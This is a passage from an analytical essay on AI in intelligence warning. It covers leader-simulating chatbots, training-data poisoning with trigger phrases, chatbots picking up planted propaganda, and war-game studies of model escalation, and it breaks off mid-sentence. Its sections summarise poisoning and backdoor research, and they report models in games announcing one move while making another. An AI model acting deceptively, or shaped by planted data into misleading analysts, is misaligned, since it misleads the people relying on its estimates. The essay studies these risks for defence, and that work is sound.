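CIA analysts use chatbot versions of foreign leaders to explore how those leaders think. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from that January, the agency had developed the tool over the previous two years to help teams of analysts with the much older task of compiling profiles of leaders from secret and public material. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply it had put the tool into service. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* notes that the CIA did not disclose the underlying technology or whether contractors had worked on it. Neither report gives a figure for the chatbot's accuracy.

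A simulated leader is a language model set up to answer as a particular foreign leader would. An agency could build and use a simple one like this:

1. Analysts gather the leader's speeches, interviews and past decisions, with secret reporting if the system is secure enough to hold it.
2. They write a profile of his aims, fears, advisers and habits in negotiation.
3. They instruct a language model to answer as this person, and a search program supplies relevant passages from the file with each question.
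4. An analyst describes a situation, such as A calling up its reserves, and asks what he would do.
5. The analyst changes the wording and the details and asks again, to see whether the answer holds.

The agency could also make the imitation more lifelike by training the model further on the leader's own words. But sounding like B's leader is much easier than deciding as he would, and speechwriters may have written most of those words.

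Fearon's problem applies here too, because a leader's public statements are what he wanted others to hear. A model that reproduced them perfectly would repeat his bluffs and denials. Secret reporting might correct for this, but the analysts' profile also reflects their own theory of him. If they believe B's leader is cautious, they will describe him as cautious, and the simulated leader will probably give cautious answers. Citing these answers in an estimate would count the analysts' opinion twice.

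Repeating the question doesn't solve this. If the simulated leader chooses war in 30 of 100 runs, A has learned how often this model chooses war when given this profile and question, not that the chance of war is 30%.

There is some evidence that language models can imitate individuals, though it comes from ordinary people. In a 2024 study, the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. The simulations answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If a participant repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, their simulation would get about 68% right.

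That is an impressive result, but B's leader won't sit for a two-hour interview and would have good reason to lie if he did. The survey also measured attitudes, while A wants to know about a decision that B's leader may face only once, under pressure and with his generals present.

An agency could test its simulated leaders on real decisions made after the model's training ended. It might ask how each leader would respond to new sanctions, whom he would dismiss, or whether he would attend a summit, and then wait to see what he does. It should compare the simulation's accuracy with that of the human analysts who follow him and of a simple rule, such as assuming that he will do what he did last time. The agency should also check that its simulated leaders differ from one another. If simulations of six different autocrats give much the same answers, the model is probably producing a generic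 autocrat's answers rather than each leader's own.

Without such a record, analysts can use a simulated leader to generate hypotheses but should not treat its answers as evidence. Suppose an analyst asks the simulated leader of B why he would call up reservists if he didn't plan to attack. It might suggest that he feared a coup and wanted loyal units near the capital. The idea is useful even if the model produced it for no good reason, because A's analysts can check in an afternoon whether reserve units are moving towards the capital.

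Analysts would be mistaken to write in the estimate that B's leader "would probably back down" because his simulation did. Balakrishnan and colleagues think digital copies of leaders could bring analysts very close to a leader's thinking, but they would treat AI models' output as data points for an analyst, not as finished intelligence. Even "data point" overstates the value of an untested simulated leader's answer, which stays the same until somebody in A updates the file, whereas an intercepted call from B can change when B's plans change. If a simulated leader built up a good record on real decisions, analysts could reasonably give its forecasts the weight that record supported.

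Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest a further danger. Leaders trust their personal impressions of an adversary, sometimes over much better evidence, so an hour talking to a convincing imitation of B's leader might give A's leader as much confidence as a real summit would.

### The case for human sources

In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan argues that AI will make human spies more valuable. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer, who recruits and runs agents. His argument is mainly economic. As AI makes satellite images and other technical collection cheap, a country's rivals will have them too, and the advantage will come from what machines can't collect. He lists foreign leaders' intentions among the things that only human sources may be able to obtain.

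Israel's experience in 1973 gives this some support. Late on 5 October, when military intelligence still thought war unlikely, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official spying for Israel, told the head of Mossad at a meeting in London that war would begin the next day. But human sources can be doubted too, and Zeira, the military intelligence chief at the time, later argued that Marwan had been a double agent.

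The Russian case shows the value of secret intelligence, but it does not clearly show the value of spies in particular. Bick and Potter write of specific intelligence on Moscow's plans, which could have come from an intercept as easily as from a person.

Mulligan acknowledges that AI will make human sources harder to use. A fraud with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent years of convincing reports, and cameras with face recognition will make it more dangerous to meet a real agent. But AI may also help vet sources. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field.

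Even a perfect lie detector would not catch an honest source who was wrong. If Lavrov really did not know of the plan to invade Ukraine, an agent in his office could have reported in good faith that there was none. A's analysts therefore need to know both whether a source is telling the truth and whether he is able to learn of a decision. If B's leader has not yet decided, even the best-placed source can report only what the leader seems inclined to do.

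## Adversaries who shape what the machine sees

Honest sources can mislead A by accident, and B can do so deliberately. Once A's analysts rely on software to sort, translate and summarise their reports, B can aim its deception at that software.

### Reasons to deceive

Suppose B knows that A uses the warning system from the earlier example, which has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If B is preparing to attack, it wants to avoid setting off an alarm. Say it hides enough of its preparations to cut the hit rate to 30%. The chance of attack after a week without an alarm then rises from about 0.01% to about 0.07%, but A's analysts don't know this and keep using the lower figure.

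If B does not plan to attack, it may still want the alarm to sound, because a frightened A might hand over the border province. This is an ordinary bluff, except that B now has to trigger a warning from software as well as convince people.

B may also want to set off so many alarms that A stops listening. If B set off the system with suspicious activity in 20% of quiet weeks, A would hear about ten false alarms a year, and the chance of attack after each alarm would fall from 1.8% to 0.45%. B could then prepare a real attack more or less openly. A Kremlin campaign called Operation Overload tried something similar, flooding fact-checkers with requests to debunk false claims, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. The drawback for B is that once A has learned to ignore alarms, B's threats won't frighten it much either.

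A third country, C, might gain if A and B fought each other. It could send A forged evidence that B was about to attack, and a denial from B would carry little weight. But C doesn't command B's army, and if B's brigades are in their barracks, A's satellites will show them there. The forgery would therefore be most convincing during B's autumn exercise, when the brigades really are at the border and only their purpose is in doubt.

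### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data. Much of that data comes from the public web, and there is far too much for anyone to read.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted text it takes to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed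 that an attacker would need to plant a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

The result is solid but narrow. A's analysts would notice gibberish at once, but they might never notice a model that slightly understated the threat from B, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could train a model to do that. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect survives the later training that makes a raw model a helpful and safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the planted text made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

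*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines two of the missing steps. It first estimates that text an outsider adds to other people's web pages would get through developers' filters on about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set. The researchers simulated this and planted nothing on real websites.

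They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. At the highest dose, their largest model preferred the favoured company in about 72% of comparisons, against 53% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training removed most of this effect, bringing the figures to 54% and 51%, and it removed more in large models than in small ones. That is good news for A, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models an agency would buy.

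Even a false belief that survives may not change what the model does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave eight models further training on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. They also had the models answer yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, where a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of city. In the game, the models chose the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

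A model can also answer direct questions correctly while making choices that reflect false training statements, which is worse for A. In two small models trained on fewer false statements, many of the choices that switched from the true capital to the false one involved countries whose capital the model still got right when asked directly. A might quiz its model on B's order of battle, get perfect answers, and still receive distorted estimates.

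The same paper describes a test closer to intelligence work. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the misleading posts, models reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Some repeated the story without the number. A's leader reads briefings, and models made the claim in seven of nine answers when asked to write a public one.

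A government may distort models without trying to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training set shared long passages with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in the data. After the team trained a small model on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time.

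Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also answered more favourably about a government in its own language where the press was less free. The researchers acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone, and they believe the influence has so far been unintentional. They measured how favourable the answers were, which is quite different from forecasting war. But A's analysts could easily ask the same question about B in both languages and check whether the probability changes.

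### Planted text that chatbots find

Poisoning has to happen before a model is trained. Text on the web can affect a chatbot's output much faster, because many chatbots search for recent pages while they answer. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with few obvious human readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named the practice "LLM grooming" described influence over chatbots as only the network's "potential intent". In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) count 6.3 million articles from the network in 2025, repeating 115 false claims.

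Researchers disagree about how often this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers and gave no real answer in another 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports on 416 answers collected from four chatbots a month later. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited the network. The paper criticizes NewsGuard because it did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones, and counted answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

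Those criticisms are fair, but the lower figure is fragile too. All 416 answers came from asking 13 questions repeatedly on a single day, so a different 13 might have given a quite different result.

The two sides also disagree about why chatbots cite the network. The critics attribute it to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. In their test, nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions about things the mainstream press had not covered. They conclude that ordinary users will rarely see such material.

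This is much less reassuring for A's analysts, because much of their job is asking very specific questions about things the press has not covered. The first hours of a border incident are almost by definition a data void. If an analyst asks which of B's units crossed a river at dawn, the only pages on the subject may be ones B wrote the night before.

Later audits fall between the two figures. Marchl and colleagues found that in April 2026 the chatbot Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to the kind of questions typical users ask, and pro-Iranian claims in 4 of 20. Because the samples are so small, a result of 3 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 tools on ten pro-China claims and found rates of 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin. NPR's *We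 tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots handled 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods "surprisingly well", but that some of the AI summaries above search results deserved more caution.

The audits used different claims, so they can't show whether chatbots are getting better. Headline figures may also measure different things. In NewsGuard's August 2026 comparison, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to refusals to answer. An analyst who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

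Blocking unreliable sites is only a partial defense. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on a Russian social media platform, The Decoder reported. Reputable outlets can also publish falsehoods. In June 2025, The Telegraph and an Australian outlet carried a story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline, Cargolux, said its tracking data showed that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but NewsGuard found that chatbots treated the story as fact. Such a story is difficult for a warning service to handle because it is a false indicator of military support reported by two reputable outlets.

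### Forged evidence and avoided indicators

One of the claims Claude repeated in 2026 began as a forged video. It bore the logo of the French magazine Le Point and alleged that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had deserted. Claude cited an article on a Pravda site that repeated the allegation. Software that detects forged video would not have helped by then, because the claim had become text. A's analysts would need the original file, or at least a note that the whole story rested on a video.

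Analysts who have the file could look for signs of editing and compare the voice with real recordings. But a forger can run the same commercial detector first and release only what passes. A forged recording of B's general ordering an advance also doesn't have to go undetected for long if A's leader hears it an hour before he must decide.

B can also hide the evidence that A looks for. In 1995, American officials tried to talk India's government out of a nuclear test by showing it satellite images of the preparations. India hid its next preparations better, and American agencies gave no warning of its May 1998 tests.

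An AI model may draw on thousands of weak signals, which are harder for B to learn and suppress than a list of thirty indicators. But A's own analysts may not know which signals matter most to the model, so if B did find out, perhaps by breaking into the system, the analysts might not notice that the model could no longer warn them.

### The Normandy deception

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used Operation Fortitude to persuade German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. An invented army group under General George Patton appeared to be preparing to land there. The Allies used false radio traffic and dummy landing craft, but they relied heavily on double agents. The most famous, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol García, had spent years earning German trust, partly by sending true reports. Three days after the landings, he reported that Normandy was a diversion,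 and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

The Allies had advantages that few deceivers can expect. Britain controlled Germany's agents in the country, German aircraft could photograph little of England, and decrypted German messages showed whether the deception was working.

A modern deceiver could partly make up for lacking that last advantage by rehearsing. If A uses a commercial model, B can buy access to it and test a thousand versions of a false story before publishing one. B's copy would lack A's secret files and any special training A has given the model, but the Allies had nothing like it in 1944. B also doesn't need a trusted double agent like Pujol, because even an unknown web page can influence the model if it turns up in a search and looks relevant.

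The bigger change is that more people can make the same mistake. German officers who read Pujol's message could disagree about it, but a model that misreads a planted story may put the same error into every analyst's summary on the same morning. If A's allies use that model too, their agreement will look like independent confirmation when it is the same error counted again.

Deception has also become harder in some ways. Planted web text is public, so A can find it, and A can correct a shared model for everyone at once. B may also never learn whether A's system retrieved the story. Nobody has published a test of this on a working warning service, so the comparison rests on reasoning and on experiments with ordinary chatbots and small models.

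### Why deception is still hard

Software can also make B's task harder. Suppose a forged order says that B's 4th Brigade will move at dawn. A person may take a day to check it against fuel deliveries, radio traffic, railway timetables and last night's satellite images. A program could do it in minutes and show that the brigade has no fuel. It could also flag forty articles that appeared within an hour and share the same odd phrase. These uses are plausible, and matching copied text is clearly feasible, since Waight's team did it across millions of documents. But the chatbot audits tested tools that had only public text, so they don't show how well a model would do if it also had intercepts and imagery.

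A state that wants to mislead a rival has to deceive several kinds of intelligence collection at once. Suppose a false story has an even chance of fooling each of the rival's imagery analysts, signals analysts and human sources. If the three judge separately, the story fools all of them one time in eight. If the same model summarises all three streams before anyone sees them, and the model has absorbed the false story, the chance could be much closer to one in two. The rival can keep most of the protection by having people or a different model assess each stream before combining them, though it then loses some of the speed it bought the software for.

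Large military preparations are the hardest to fake or hide, as Russia's build-up around Ukraine showed. An adversary would have a better chance of misleading the state watching it about its own leader's intentions, because that state may have only one source on them and nothing to compare it with.

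## Whether language models lean towards hostile readings

A language model may overestimate or underestimate an adversary's hostility when the evidence is ambiguous, even if nobody is trying to deceive it. If most of its errors go in one direction, the model has a lean. Analysts can average out random error by asking the same question several times, but this doesn't remove a lean. A lean of a few percentage points may be enough to push an estimate over the threshold for mobilising.

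A's analysts could ask a model to judge a threat (is B preparing to attack?), predict a move (what will B do if A calls up its reserves?) or choose an action (what should A do?). A model might lean towards hostility in one of these tasks but not in the others. For example, it might put the chance of attack at a sensible 5% and still recommend mobilising, because it treats a missed attack as 50 times worse than a false alarm. A's leader could accept that estimate and still reject the advice. Most published experiments test the choice of action, so they give only indirect evidence about how models judge threats or predict moves.

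### Choosing an action

In an early war-game study from 2024 that most later papers cite, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a language model play all eight countries in a fourteen-day crisis. Each day, every country picked from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in the study escalated. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Those models are now long out of date, and the escalation scores measured what the countries did, not how well the models judged other countries' intentions.

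Elbaum and Panter reran the version of the game that starts without an attack. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each condition, and chose it partly because it had little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average was 6.37 with the original settings, and simple changes lowered it:

| Change | Average escalation score |
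|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Ask the model to weigh its objectives against the risks before acting | 4.61 |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Ask the model to consider de-escalation before acting | 2.76 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Adding a fifty-word summary of research on escalation to the instructions helped much less, with a reduction of about 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one game is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the changes are free and worth trying on other models.

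Telling a model to consider de-escalation, or lowering its temperature, would be less suitable for estimates. The instruction is reasonable for a model that recommends actions, but it could lower a model's estimate of the chance of attack whether or not an adversary was preparing one. A lower temperature would make the estimates more alike without making them more accurate.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models many separate questions instead of having them play a long game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight American and Chinese models answered every version of each one five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear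 choices, nearly all of them threats, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country is a poor guide to how forceful a model will be.

The country the model advised made a larger difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may arise because models asked what North Korea should do instead predicted what it would do. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use.

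*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier benchmark from a team that also included Jensen, also found that models' recommendations depended on the country, but it found the opposite pattern. According to Elbaum and Panter, its seven models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and different measures of force, but their conflicting results still show that neither pattern holds for language models in general.

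For estimates, the most worrying result in the newer benchmark is how often the models' answers changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If threat estimates vary as much, the number that reaches A's leader could depend on which run an analyst happened to keep.

### Predicting a move

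Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, comes closer to testing judgement. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides worked through the same steps without seeing the other's current move:

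1. The model assessed the situation and rated its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and chose what it would really do, which could be different.

The models chose from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible about half the time, and Gemini only 21% of the time. That was broadly fair, since Gemini's actions matched its announcements in 50% of turns, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. But relying on a general rating was dangerous because Claude's reliability changed with the level of conflict. It did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels, but went further than announced 70% of the time in the middle of the scale. Its opponents could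 see its recent record but did not adapt. A's analysts would make the same mistake if they believed B in a crisis because it had been honest about fishing rights.

The predictions showed no common lean:

| Model | Average size of error | Average lean | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too aggressive | 6% | 86% |
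| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too restrained | 11% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too aggressive | 8% | 79% |

Gemini predicted more aggression than its opponents showed, GPT-5.2 predicted less, and Claude's predictions had almost no bias either way. But Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games. A model can therefore predict its opponents' aggression with little bias and still act very aggressively, so an aggressive choice doesn't show that the model read its opponent as hostile.

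The averages in the table are rough. A nuclear threat and a limited nuclear strike are 100 points apart, twice the gap between a border incursion and all-out conventional war, so a few errors about nuclear moves can dominate a model's average. The average also depends on the model's opponents. GPT-5.2 played six of its 13 games against Claude, which often did more than it announced, and some of GPT-5.2's apparent optimism may come from facing Claude so often.

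A model that leans towards predicting aggression on average can still fail to predict the most serious attacks. In one game, Gemini wrote in its analysis that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a strategic strike. But it then predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 destroyed it on that turn.

Payne's games provide very little evidence of how models judge threats, because the briefings already contain that judgement. In one scenario, the model's own intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the opponent is in the final stages of preparing a nuclear first strike, so a model that believes this is only following its instructions.

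Opponents in a game are also other language models. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) instead compared models' predictions with what real governments did. They asked four fairly small models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions, then checked the answers against the recorded votes. The models overstated the Western members' support for the resolutions.

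In another test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which country had most likely cast it. The models mostly picked Russia. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because nobody had vetoed those resolutions. But Russia has used its veto more than any other member, so a careful analyst given the same false premise might well have guessed Russia too. The comparison with real votes is better evidence, although predicting a UN vote is very different from predicting an invasion.

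### Judging the threat

One way to test judgement is to change only the countries in a report. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61 invented incidents, such as war crimes and acts of aggression, in which one country harmed another. It swapped attacker and victim and gave both versions to seven models from the United States, Europe and China. The models had to classify the act under law, rate its severity and argue for each side. Another language model then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

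All seven models treated two countries less evenly when the countries were in conflict or tension than when they were invented or uncontested, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Some of the gap arose because a model refused to answer, or rejected the premise, for only one of the two countries. Abboud and colleagues also found that rewording just the first sentence of a prompt caused much inconsistency, and that swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that inconsistency.

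This is fairly strong evidence that a model's account of an event can depend on who did it. It doesn't show whether models overrate threats in general, since the score measures the size of the difference between two answers. Each scenario also described an attack that had already happened, so the models never had to judge whether one was coming.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models leaned towards charitable readings, though the study concerned the motives of individuals. In their main scenario, a doctor reports a colleague who is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models rated the doctor as more concerned for others and less intent on harming his colleague than human readers did. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people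 said in their own words that the employee wanted to hurt, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers.

But when Wu and Shi added one sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% of Gemma's answers named a hostile motive. If models treat governments the same way, they might give a bare report of B's build-up a mild reading, but a much more hostile one if the report follows a paragraph about B's lost province. Somebody in A chooses that paragraph, perhaps without much thought. The human readers are also an imperfect standard, because nobody can know the real motive of an invented doctor.

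The evidence on whether the prompt's language matters is mixed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the same game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. Each model advised a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When that power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

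The language in which Claude reasoned mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. But the opponent was defenceless, so there was no threat to judge. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) came closer to testing judgement and found that switching between English, French, Russian and Chinese rarely changed a model's stance on a country. Language may affect how much weight a model gives to the deaths it would cause more than it affects whom the model blames, but the two experiments are too different to establish that.

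### Where a lean might come from

Historians have written far more about crises such as July 1914 than about military exercises that ended peacefully. Build-ups that led to war may therefore be heavily overrepresented in the text used to train language models. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base is consistent with this, because it learned from text without later training on human preferences, but one model is weak evidence. Payne adds that Cold War literature on strategy often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

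Some of the aggression comes from the design of the tests. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. In Jensen's crisis questions, four of the five options were threats or uses of force. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers. Touchent designed his game so that launching always guaranteed victory. These are sensible ways to study how models behave under pressure, but an analyst's question about B needn't contain any such incentive.

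Telling a model to play a role may add to the effect. Touchent told his models that their leadership expected them to win, and Payne described one of his leaders as dramatic and unpredictable. The role can't explain all of it, since Payne's models kept their characteristic habits whichever side they played. Still, an agency that tells a model to "act as A's national security adviser" before asking for a probability adds a role that isn't necessary for the estimate.

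Safety training probably pushes models away from hostile readings. Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 restrained, though he says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. That restraint was much weaker when the model faced a deadline. The median of its highest escalation in each game was 175 points in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. A test with no time pressure could therefore mislead A's analysts about how the same model will behave in the last week of an ultimatum.

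A model might also detect malice but give a charitable answer to be polite. Wu and Shi tested this in Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's internal activity. For hostile motives, the internal reading was about as low as the stated rating, so they found no hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the stated rating was higher than the internal one. If this carries over to governments, telling a model to be blunt might make it less flattering about B without making it more alert to an attack.

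### Three objections

Most of the alarming results come from war games, and it is fair to object that playing a war game is different from assessing an adversary. The objection applies less to Payne's predictions, which are a form of assessment even if the opponents were other models. The models' choices in the games also become relevant if an agency uses one system both to draft an estimate and to suggest how the leader might respond.

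Models also change within months. Payne expected newer versions that might behave differently to replace his three soon, so his numbers are a poor basis for choosing a model today. Some patterns last longer, though. Wu and Shi found the same pattern of charitable readings in recent Claude models as in five models they had tested earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Old results are useful mainly for showing an agency what to test for in a new version.

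People escalate in games too, and neither Payne nor Jensen's team had people play the same scenarios for comparison. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but those models are also old. For threat assessment, models should be compared with what governments actually do as well as with human analysts, because both analysts and models can be wrong about what a government will do.

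### An experiment to measure a lean

An agency could measure a lean in threat assessments directly by combining parts of these designs:

1. Write 100 short reports of military build-ups in which the evidence is mixed, and state in each what is normal for that country and season.
2. Make eight versions of each report that differ only in the names of the two countries. Use rivals, friendly neighbours and invented states.
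3. Translate every version into two more languages, and vary the language in which the model reasons separately.
4. Add a sentence about a grievance to some copies, and a neutral sentence of similar length to others.
5. Ask for the probability of an attack within two months, the country's most likely next move, and the best response. Put each question in a separate session and repeat it 20 times.

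Reports used to test for a lean towards hostile readings have to be ambiguous, because a lean may not show when the facts are plain. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), researchers changed the religion, gender or race of people in emergency reports and gave the reports to eleven models. The change made almost no difference when violence was already under way, and all the sizeable differences came from the other scenarios. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) likewise found more nationality bias in ambiguous cases than in clear ones. The question should also not hint at the answer the analyst expects, since models tend to agree with their users.

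With three languages, the basic version needs 100 × 8 × 3 × 20 = 48,000 answers to each question from each model. That is about an eighth as many as Jensen's team collected, so the cost is no obstacle.

A model should sometimes give different answers for different countries, because some have attacked their neighbours more often than others. The agency can allow for this by also asking the model for a probability before it sees the report. Suppose the model moves from 5% to 20% for a rival after reading the report, but from 0.5% to 1.5% for a friendly neighbour. The report has multiplied the odds by 4.75 for the rival and by about 3 for the neighbour, so the model has treated the same evidence as more than one and a half times as strong when it concerned the rival.

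This would reveal uneven treatment, but not whether the model overrates threats from everyone. To test that, the agency needs real build-ups that took place after the model's training ended. If the model gave an average probability of 10% across 400 of them, about 40 should have ended in an attack. If only three did, the model clearly leans towards hostile readings. A charitable lean would be much harder to detect. With the same three attacks, a model that averaged 0.25% would have predicted one, and the difference between one and three could easily be chance.

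The agency should give its own analysts the same reports with the same names swapped. If the analysts lean in the same direction as the model, neither will be much use for catching the other's mistakes.

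## How analysts and leaders treat a machine's judgement

An analyst who doesn't share a model's leaning can still pass on its mistakes by accepting its drafts too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines it as relying on an algorithm more than its reliability justifies, and defines the opposite, algorithm aversion, as discarding an algorithm despite evidence that one should rely on it.

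Suppose an analyst in A and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about B. Both are right on 55, only the model is right on 25, only the analyst is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. The analyst alone would get 70 right, and by always deferring to the model she would get 80. She could do better by choosing when to defer. If she followed the model on 20 of the 25 questions where only it is right, and on just 3 of the 15 where only she is right, she would get 87. If she instead changed the same number of answers, 23, at random among the 40 on which she and the model disagree, she would get about 76.

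People rely on a machine well when they follow it mainly when it is right, and counting how often they follow it doesn't measure this. Most people learn when to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong, but attacks are too rare for an analyst to learn this way about a warning system.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Misplaced reliance on automation can be fatal. Horowitz and Kahn recount that errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Human mistakes and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings also contributed.

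Horowitz and Kahn used a similar task in their own experiment. They asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

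Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. That includes rounds in which the advice matched what they had already said, so the rate among real disagreements was presumably higher. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching depended on how much people already knew about AI:

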